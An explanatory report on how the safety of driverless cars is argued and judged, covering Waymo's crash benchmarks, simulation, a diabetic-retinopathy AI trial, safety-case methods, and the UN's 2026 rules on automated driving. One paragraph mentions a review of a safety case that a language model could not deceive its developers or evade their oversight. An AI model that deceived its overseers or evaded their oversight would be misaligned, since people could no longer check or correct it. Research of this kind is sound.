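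The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with an average of four. Waymo makes this calculation for map squares of about half a square mile. When the company introduced the adjustment in 2024, it raised the human benchmark by 18% to 29%, depending on the outcome, according to Waymo's (2025) release notes for the data. If it still raises the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, removing both corrections would leave a reduction of about 66%.

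The corrections therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage, but the advantage would exist without them. Even if the benchmark for serious crashes were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have had 90% fewer serious crashes, with the lower end of the interval at about 70%.

### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so the record supports the claim that the cars cause less total harm, but it does not show that they are as safe as a competent and careful driver. Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulation, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

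Taxis also travel empty between fares, with nobody inside to injure, which probably accounts for part of the reduction in injuries. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

Quartz summarised other criticisms in July 2026: the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, severe crashes are few, and most of the analysis comes from Waymo or its partners. Driving only on these roads limits where the result applies. The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the cities compared get no appreciable snow. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages.

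Company authorship matters less because Waymo publishes the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark counts, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Questions from two outside readers contributed to changes in its October 2024 release. Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its own total, and introduced the location adjustment, which raised the total for human drivers. But outsiders still depend on the company for the mileage and for many decisions about how to classify crashes. For example, if Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category.

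The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims, which depend partly on who was responsible, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The injury figure is based on two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26, and its uncertainty interval is 72% to 99%. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the cars' newness explains little of the difference. Waymo staff co-wrote the analysis, so it is not fully independent.

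The software objection is more serious in principle, because Waymo combines miles driven by many versions. Waymo's successive reports help answer this objection. In March 2026 Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer over 220 million. At the current benchmark rate, all three reports are consistent with the same three crashes. The percentage rose because the fleet drove about 100 million more miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 22 over that distance. By the rule of three, those recent miles alone imply at least 86% fewer serious crashes, although late police reports could still add to the count.

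Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes statistically, and reports them together with serious injuries. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, though that average includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

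An average can also hide a specific dangerous behaviour. Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses, even though its injury figures were still good.

### Whether the cars are equally safe for everyone

Waymo's files give the type, date and place of each crash and whether it involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. They don't give the age or race of the people hit, so nobody can use them to check whether the cars protect children as well as adults. The audits of pedestrian detectors found stronger evidence of a gap between children and adults than of any other disparity.

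Researchers could compare neighbourhoods by matching the crash addresses and the mileage in each map square with census data on income or race. This would show what kind of neighbourhood people were hit in, but not their own income or race, since a pedestrian hit downtown may live elsewhere.

Better records would not help much yet, because Waymo's cars have had only seven crashes that injured pedestrians. Suppose a tenth of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers would have involved children. Even if none of Waymo's seven did, the rule of three would show only that the cars hit at least 68% fewer children than human drivers, compared with a measured reduction of 93% for all pedestrians. A child's risk could be several times higher than the overall figure suggests without appearing in the record, so the claim of equal safety remains almost untested.

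### What simulation adds

Developers can test rare situations far more often in simulation than on the road. By 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. The gain comes from skipping the uneventful miles. Developers estimate how often each dangerous situation occurs, simulate it many times to find how often the car crashes, multiply the two and add up the results:

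crashes per mile = sum of (situations per mile × chance of a crash in each)

If a child runs out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and the simulated car hits the child once in 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is one such collision per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter this situation 3,000 times, but a computer can simulate it 3,000 times in hours.

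Both numbers in the product can be wrong. If the simulated camera images are too clean and a real car would hit the child once in 200 runs, the true rate is five times the estimate. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

Engineers check a simulator by running the same situations on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the child, and comparing braking times, stopping distances and detection failures. They can also replay recorded drives to see whether the simulator reproduces what happened, or use it to predict crash rates for a new city and compare them with the later record. By the rule of three, 300 track runs without a collision put the upper limit on the collision rate at 1%, ten times the simulated rate. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs. Track tests can therefore expose a badly wrong simulator more easily than they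 can confirm a very low crash rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate 20 years on in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit is now how far engineers trust the simulator and the program that judges whether each run succeeded. If they think there is a 5% chance that the simulator is seriously misleading, another billion simulated miles will not raise their confidence in the system much above 95%.

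Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that Waymo's cars could prevent many deaths. But the simulations leave out crashes that only a machine would cause, such as when a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

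### A clinical trial of an autonomous system

Medicine offers a different model, in which investigators commit to a test before they see any results. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system it had allowed on the market. A clinic assistant photographs a diabetic patient's retinas, and the software decides, without a doctor interpreting the images, whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

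*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten US clinics. Before it began, the investigators froze the software and set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity (100% minus the miss rate) and 82.5% for specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate). An independent centre diagnosed the same patients from more detailed images.

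The system produced a result for 96.1% of the patients it could be expected to assess. Among the 819 patients with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, both of which passed their thresholds. But the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial is good evidence that the system detects at least 82% of cases and weaker evidence that it detects at least 85%.

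Waymo can still change which crash comparisons it publishes, a choice that fixing the endpoints in advance would remove. In 2025 it stopped displaying its comparison of police-reported crashes, though it kept the figures in its download files, and ended its comparison of minor property damage. It reasonably explained that Californian police records omit many minor crashes and that NHTSA had changed its reporting rules. But a reader has to judge each explanation, whereas trial investigators who dropped an endpoint after seeing the data would have broken their own plan.

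A trial of 900 people was enough because the disease is common. About a quarter of the patients had it, so the investigators could observe 198 true cases with one visit per patient. They measured only whether the diagnosis was correct. Measuring whether fewer patients went blind would have taken many more people and years of follow-up. For driverless cars, there is no equally convincing substitute for counting injuries.

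The trial was too small to provide much evidence about disparities. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity by sex, race or ethnicity. But about 29% of the participants were African American, and if the disease were equally common in every group, only 57 of them would have had it. With so few cases, the trial would reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more.

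Later studies show how much the result depends on the setting and on the definition of disease. In *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System*, van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 898 Dutch patients, scoring its performance on the same photographs under two grading schemes. Under one, 22 patients needed referral. The system found 91% of them, but because so few patients had the disease, only 12% of its referrals were correct. Under the other, stricter scheme, 73 patients needed referral and the system found 68% of them.

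Other researchers have studied whether the system gets more people examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated examination at their clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the share of Black patients who had their annual eye examination rose by about 12 percentage points at Johns Hopkins clinics that introduced the system, but hardly changed at the others. When most patients don't visit the specialist they are referred to, the system can find more disease than referral does because it examines more people, even if it misses one case in eight.

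## Writing and challenging a safety case

Zhao and colleagues calculated that confidence gained before road testing can greatly reduce the distance a car has to drive, but the developer has to justify that confidence. The evidence will include track tests, proofs about the controller and checks of the training data. A safety case is the structured argument that connects this evidence to a claim about the whole vehicle.

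### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops within 22 metres". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a log of braking tests. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. Without the argument, someone reading the test reports has to guess what the tests are supposed to prove.

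In the 1990s, engineers developed two notations for drawing safety cases. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the names above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) gives the same parts different names and draws each in its own shape.

| Part of the case | Name in CAE | Name and shape in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer asserts | Claim | Goal, a rectangle |
| Why the parts below support it | Argument | Strategy, a parallelogram |
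| The facts it rests on | Evidence | Solution, a circle |
| The conditions in which it applies | Usually text attached to the claim | Context, a rounded rectangle |

### A case for yielding at crossings

The invented case below uses GSN's structure in indented text. G marks a goal, C a context, S a strategy and E a piece of evidence.

- G1: The vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings, failing in at most 2 of every 100,000 encounters.
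  - C1: The crossings are marked and on dry city streets, in daylight, and the car travels at up to 13.4 m/s (48 km/h). In an encounter, a pedestrian is on the crossing and in view while the car is at least 30 metres away.
  - S1: The car fails if nothing detects the pedestrian in time or if the brakes do not stop it in time. Allow each kind of failure in 1 of every 100,000 encounters.
    - G2: Nothing detects the pedestrian in time in at most 1 of every 100,000 encounters.
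      - S2: Multiply the detector's miss rate by the monitor's.
        - G3: The camera-based detector misses the pedestrian in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters.
          - E1: Independent testers recorded 3,000 encounters without a miss.
        - G4: The lidar monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the detector misses.
          - E2: The monitor found the pedestrian in all 300 track runs with the detector switched off.
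    - G5: Once braking begins, the car fails to stop before the crossing in at most 1 of every 100,000 encounters.
      - E3: The car stopped within the required distance in all 300,000 logged stops.

The numbers follow from the rule of three. For example, 3,000 encounters without a miss put the 95% upper limit on the detector's miss rate at 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. To support G2 directly, testers would need 300,000 encounters without a failure. The case needs only 3,300, and that reduction depends entirely on the multiplication in S2.

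A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. An assessor might raise three against this case:

- D1, against G1: In track tests with a wheelchair user on the crossing, the car failed to stop in 3 of 40 runs.
- D2, against E1: The testers used an earlier version of the software.
- D3, against S2: With the detector switched off, the monitor faced ordinary encounters. The detector is most likely to miss people in difficult ones, such as when a parked van partly hides them, and the monitor may miss those people too.

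D1, D2 and D3 are different kinds of doubt in the scheme used in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015). D1 is a rebutting defeater, a reason the claim cannot be true. D2 is an undermining defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence. D3 is an undercutting defeater, a reason the conclusion does not follow even if we accept the evidence.

D1 defeats the case as it stands. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair and the detector misses 3 in 40 of them, failures with wheelchair users alone would occur in nearly 40 of every 100,000 encounters, and the limit is 2. The 3,000 encounters in E1 would have included only about 15 wheelchair users, so a detector with that miss rate would still have passed about one time in three. The developer could make the claim true by excluding wheelchair users from the operational design domain, but the car would then be useless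 on a public street, so the car itself has to improve.

The developer can answer D2 by repeating the tests or by showing that the update did not affect detection. To answer D3, testers could replay 300 encounters that the detector had missed. If the monitor missed 15 of them, or 5%, neither would detect the pedestrian in 5 of every 100,000 encounters, which exceeds the limit in G2. The case would then fail even if E1 and E2 were both accurate, because S2 combined them wrongly.

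### Adding a claim about children

Nothing in G1 prevents the failures from falling mainly on children. The developer can add a sub-claim about the disparity:

- G6: In daylight, the detector's miss rate for children 50 metres away is at most 1 percentage point above its rate for adults, and neither rate exceeds 5%.
  - E4: An independent audit of 4,000 children and 4,000 adults, each photographed once at a crossing.

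Suppose the audit finds that the detector misses 2% of adults. The table shows three possible results for children.

| Children missed | Difference | 95% interval | Effect on G6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.2 points | −0.4 to 0.8 | Supports it |
| 3.2% | 1.2 points | 0.5 to 1.9 | Leaves it undecided |
| 4.0% | 2.0 points | 1.3 to 2.7 | Defeats it |

An assessor could challenge even the best of these results. If the children in the audit were all over ten, the audit provides little evidence about toddlers. The assessor could also object that the car may yield less reliably to children than to adults even if it detects both equally well, because children are more likely to run into the road and leave it less time to respond. Answering that objection would take track tests of the whole car with child-sized dummies.

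An outsider could cite the gap that Li and colleagues found in publicly available detectors. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argued in Just Auto's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians* that manufacturers probably have the same problem, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. That is a good reason to demand an audit but weak evidence about any particular car, because manufacturers do not release the details of their detectors.

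### UL 4600 and the companies' own cases

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a standards body, first published it in 2020, and the third edition added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", topics the developer should consider. A good prompt about types of pedestrian could have led the developer in the example to include wheelchair users in its tests before an assessor raised the issue.

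UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, as The Robot Report points out. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements in its scope as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company can therefore conform to the standard and still have chosen a poor acceptance criterion. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, told Mobility Engineering, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

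The standard requires an independent assessor, but this person can work for the developer. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to show the case to the public or to any outside body.

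Waymo and Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the US, have both described how they build their safety cases. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's approach, which breaks the absence of unreasonable risk into smaller criteria. For dangerous driving behaviour, these criteria cover how severe a collision could be and whether the car caused the conflict or was responding to someone else. Waymo (2025) later described twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a system is ready, and acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case.

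Aurora's case has more parts. The company says about 550 claims apply when customers run its trucks on public roads with nobody behind the wheel, and that it assigns each claim to a team that must produce the evidence. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) groups the company's safety work under headings such as driving proficiently, failing safely and continuously improving. Aurora says it has closed safety cases for several releases.

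Both companies have hired outside auditors. Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme against industry standards and best practices. According to Aurora's announcement on Business Wire, the safety consultancy Edge Case reviewed the organisation and claims of Aurora's case in 2026. Such audits can reveal a missing claim or a careless process. But to find a problem like D3, an auditor would have to examine how the tests were run and whether the results justify the conclusion. Neither company has published its complete case with the evidence, so outsiders cannot check this.

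### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubt

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way of building a safety case, partly to counter developers' tendency to look only for supporting evidence. The main rule is that the smaller claims must guarantee the larger one. If they only support it, the developer has to find what is missing or record the gap as a doubt.

Strategy S1 in the crossing case breaks this rule. It divides failures into late detection and inadequate braking, which guarantees G1 only if the car cannot fail in any other way. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state that condition as a "side-claim" and support it, usually with a hazard analysis. Here the side-claim is false because the car could detect a person in time but fail to brake because its software predicted her path wrongly, as in the Tempe crash. The developer could fill this gap with a formal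 proof that a separate controller starts braking whenever the detector or monitor reports someone on the crossing within stopping distance.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. There were no misses in E1's 3,000 recorded encounters. G3 is a claim about future encounters, so to infer it from E1, the developer has to show that the recorded streets and pedestrians resemble those the car will meet.

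Evidence should also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of its weight, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking, is

weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true. A monitor that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would complete the 300 runs in E2 without a miss 74% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 100 would do so 5% of the time. The clean result is therefore 15 times as likely from the better monitor. But a monitor that misses 1 in 500 would pass 55% of the time, so the same result barely distinguishes it from the best one. Bloomfield and Rushby also show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone. Another 300 successful runs on the same track would surprise nobody, so a different kind of test is usually worth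 more.

Reviewers can apply this idea without calculating anything. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case for the claim that a language model lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its developers and evade their oversight. The reviewers graded each body of evidence on a five-level scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for narrow claims about the model's behaviour in the tests, but only weak support for broader claims about its abilities in real use. Evidence about a driverless car often has the same weakness, because track tests support claims about how the car drives on the track much better than claims about how it drives on the street.

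*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 makes doubts part of the safety case. A developer or assessor records a doubt, called a defeater, and attaches it to the part of the case they question. Every claim that depends on that part then counts as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. The developer can refute the defeater with argument and evidence, or accept it and change the system or the case. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see how it was answered.

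The developer can also accept a doubt as a residual risk if its likelihood and worst consequences are small enough. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to manage their total. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable where a hundred would not. The case is finished when the developer is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

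Attempts to express overall confidence as a number have gone badly. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods by altering the inventors' own examples, and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 method multiplied together the confidence in each part. In the crossing case, 95% confidence in each of G3, G4 and G5 would give 0.95³, or 86%, for G1. If the developer deleted the claim about braking, the result would rise to 90%, even though the case would now be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby recognised this problem but expected human judgement to correct it. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use, and said they had developed more precise methods that consider why the smaller claims support the larger one.

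A simpler approach is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as x|y, where people have identified y defeaters and resolved x of them. If the developer had resolved only D2, the crossing case would score 1|3. But the developer could raise the score to 8|10 by listing and resolving seven trivial doubts, even though the car would still fail to stop for wheelchair users.

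### Recent cases for self-driving software

Many newer driving systems use one large network for the whole task, so a developer cannot divide the safety argument neatly into detection, prediction and braking. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve divide it by the development process instead. They split a vehicle's life into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in service. For each stage, they ask whether the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment are suitable, and how the developer has checked each one, which produces at least 150 sub-cases.

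They applied the framework to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks, and published three partial sub-cases. These list the documents that would serve as evidence. For example, the evidence that suitable people carry out the testing would be their CVs and reports confirming that they are qualified. The sub-cases contain no test results and no defeaters, although defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0. The row for running the tests mistakenly repeats the sub-claim about setting up the test environment.

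The framework from Chen and colleagues covers every stage of development. They say it makes the argument complete, but that is true only in this sense, because a developer could fill in all 150 sub-cases without asking whether the car stops for wheelchair users. The case study is evidence that engineers can organise the paperwork for a real product in this way. To learn whether the framework improves safety arguments, researchers would have to give assessors cases with known flaws and compare how many flaws they found with and without the framework.

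Driving models that combine vision and language take camera images and written instructions, and produce driving actions and explanations. This creates another problem, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) created two reusable GSN arguments, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. They extended the usual automotive hazard analysis to include the outcomes of safe instructions, and considered nine situations, such as overtaking and waiting at an intersection.

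They used these patterns to build a case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator called CARLA using only a camera. This case study is their only evaluation, and they do not report an independent review of the case or a comparison with one built another way. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which affect its score in the simulator but are not a hazard on a road. They also found that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on the situation. "Turn left" is harmless on an empty street but dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing the side road, so a case for a real car would need evidence that the model can distinguish such situations.

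In 2023 Borg and colleagues published a more complete safety case for a much smaller system, SMIRK, which makes emergency stops for pedestrians. They released the full case for its learned component, along with the software and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but outsiders can check its evidence, which they cannot do for Waymo's or Aurora's cases.

### The Nimrod case and confirmation bias

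In September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case that was supposed to identify such dangers in the Nimrod fleet.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many there were. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

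Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper that this danger is inherent in safety cases, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. In a later paper, summarised by Chen and colleagues, she criticised GSN for helping engineers to present an argument without helping them to judge the quality of its content. Engineers sometimes draw GSN diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

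Leveson also pointed out that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one or give the author's opinion, without testing whether the method works. There is still little evidence on that question. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. Their work shows what users believe about safety cases but does not measure the effect on accidents. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Serious leaks later became less common, but companies had also changed their equipment, training and management, so nobody knows how much the safety cases contributed. A controlled comparison would be difficult, because major accidents are rare and a regulator could not reasonably exempt half of an industry from safety work. There is also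 little evidence for the alternatives, including the objectives in DO-178C.

Independent review can help correct bias in a safety case, but it is not always reliable. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work when it should not have. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence against bias, but note that developers usually involve them only occasionally and late, when changes to the design are expensive.

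Another reply is to build the safety case on evidence from hazard analysis. Gleirscher and Carlan's *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes an argument pattern that uses the results of earlier hazard analyses, including STPA. Engineers carry out those analyses to find hazards rather than to show that the system is safe, so the evidence should be less selective. This adopts much of Leveson's advice within a safety case. It would probably have helped with the Nimrod only if the engineers had analysed the open hazards properly.

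Assurance 2.0 requires a search for defeaters. This is the most direct answer to Leveson, because someone has to look for reasons why the claim is false and everyone can see which doubts remain. Yu and colleagues note that some researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters. But a team under pressure to release a product can still meet the search requirement by listing only doubts it knows it can answer. The search is more convincing if the people who conduct it do not report to the managers responsible for the release date and can look at test data as well as the argument.

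Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the system write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Following this advice would be difficult for a case with 550 claims, but a developer could at least put the most serious unresolved doubts on the first page.

### From safety to ethics

The same structure can support claims about ethics. Porter, Habli and colleagues at the University of York published a GSN pattern called PRAISE for arguing that using an autonomous system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Its main principles are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for human autonomy and justice. Transparency supports these, because people cannot judge the other claims without information about the system.

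To use the pattern, developers identify everyone the system affects. They then set out each group's benefits and risks, and how far its members can control their exposure to the system. The claim about justice is that the resulting distribution of benefits and risks is fair. For a driverless taxi, passengers receive most of the benefit and choose to take the ride, while pedestrians bear some of the risk without choosing it. Claim G6 from the crossing case could serve as evidence that children do not bear much more of the risk than adults. It would not be enough to establish fairness, because a car could detect adults and children equally well and still impose an unfair risk on both.

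York's BIG argument (Habli and colleagues, 2025) places a safety case within this wider setting. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A developer using it weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity, joins the social and technical evidence, and follows established safety practice. The argument combines PRAISE with York's methods for whole systems (SACE) and learned components (AMLAS). A developer could therefore trace a claim about fairness to pedestrians down to the requirements on a detector's training data.

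The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers a similar method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, with a free online tool. Users choose a goal such as fairness or explainability, break it into claims about the system and the project that produced it, and link each claim to evidence. The method covers data-driven technology in general. Digital mental healthcare has been one of its main areas of development.

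These methods make an ethical claim easier to challenge, because a critic can point to the step they reject. Two people who disagree about values, such as whether pedestrians should bear any added risk for the convenience of passengers, can locate their disagreement in the diagram, but no test result will resolve it. An ethics case is as open to confirmation bias as a safety case, and perhaps more so, because a developer can choose both the measure of fairness and the threshold.

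There is little evidence of how the methods perform in practice. Porter and colleagues demonstrated PRAISE on a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. No developer appears to have published a complete ethics case, using either York's or the Turing Institute's method, for an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or weapon in service. Lee and colleagues applied their safety case templates to a real AI system, but that system evaluates tenders for a government and does not control a machine that could injure anyone.

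## Who approves the system and what they check

Whether anyone outside the company reads a developer's safety case depends on the law, and three arrangements are common. The European Union and Japan use type approval for cars, in which a government authority examines a design before the maker may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its cars meet federal standards and the regulator investigates later if it suspects they do not. In an outside audit, a private firm examines the maker's work, either because the maker chose to hire one, as Waymo and Aurora did, or because a law requires it.

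| | Approval before use | Self-certification | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits the system's use | A public authority | The maker | Usually the maker or user, after the auditor reports |
| When an outsider first examines the evidence | Before sale | Often after a crash or complaint | Whenever the contract or law requires |
| Example | Driverless cars in the EU | Cars in the US | Hiring software in New York City |
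| Typical weakness | The authority may lack the expertise to question the maker | A false declaration can stand until someone is hurt | The auditor depends on the client for data and income |

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts that share a technical basis but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the US and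 China, and each country decides whether to write it into law.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that ask a person to take over when they leave it. The maker has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The draft required regular independent audits of these procedures, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).
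- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests.
- It must write a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- It must monitor its cars in service and report to the authorities. The draft required prompt notice of critical occurrences and periodic reports on broader trends, according to Consumer Reports (2026).

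Each car also needs a data recorder. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* points out that conventional recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian. The new recorder should capture such collisions.

Under the binding regulation, the approval authority that receives the maker's application reviews the safety case. Countries that use the template may designate another assessor. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal terms, says that the UN text divides the work between assessors and "competent personnel" instead of creating one office. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also applied to authorities that merely receive an approval from abroad, and the British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority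 granting it. This makes sense because a receiving authority does not repeat the assessment, but it also means that a careless assessment in one country can put a dangerous car on the roads of many others.

The European Union has had its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* describes how Germany's approval authority, the KBA, applies the rule. Besides examining the car, the KBA needs an initial assessment of the manufacturer and a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system before it can approve a small production run.

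The binding UN regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote. The global template has no direct legal effect until a country adopts it. China has published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

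### A standard without a pass mark

The UN rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. For example, the draft stated that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but gave no detection distance or permitted miss rate.

A safety case can cover whatever hazards a particular design creates. A fixed set of track tests covers only a few situations, and a maker could tune its software to pass them. But with a safety case, the maker chooses much of the standard the authority will judge it by. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for makers to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, with no presumption that one approach is better than another.

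That choice can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s, and the car hits her. If the maker assumes that a careful driver starts braking after 0.75 seconds and slows at 6 m/s², that driver would have stopped in 25 metres, so the car did worse than a careful driver. If the maker instead assumes a delay of 1.5 seconds and the same braking, the driver would have needed 35 metres and would also have hit her, so the collision would not count against the car.

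Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, therefore told the US regulator that the comparison needs objective criteria. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued in comments on a draft EU rule that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety themselves. An authority can reject an implausibly slow model driver, but without a common figure, two authorities could accept different figures.

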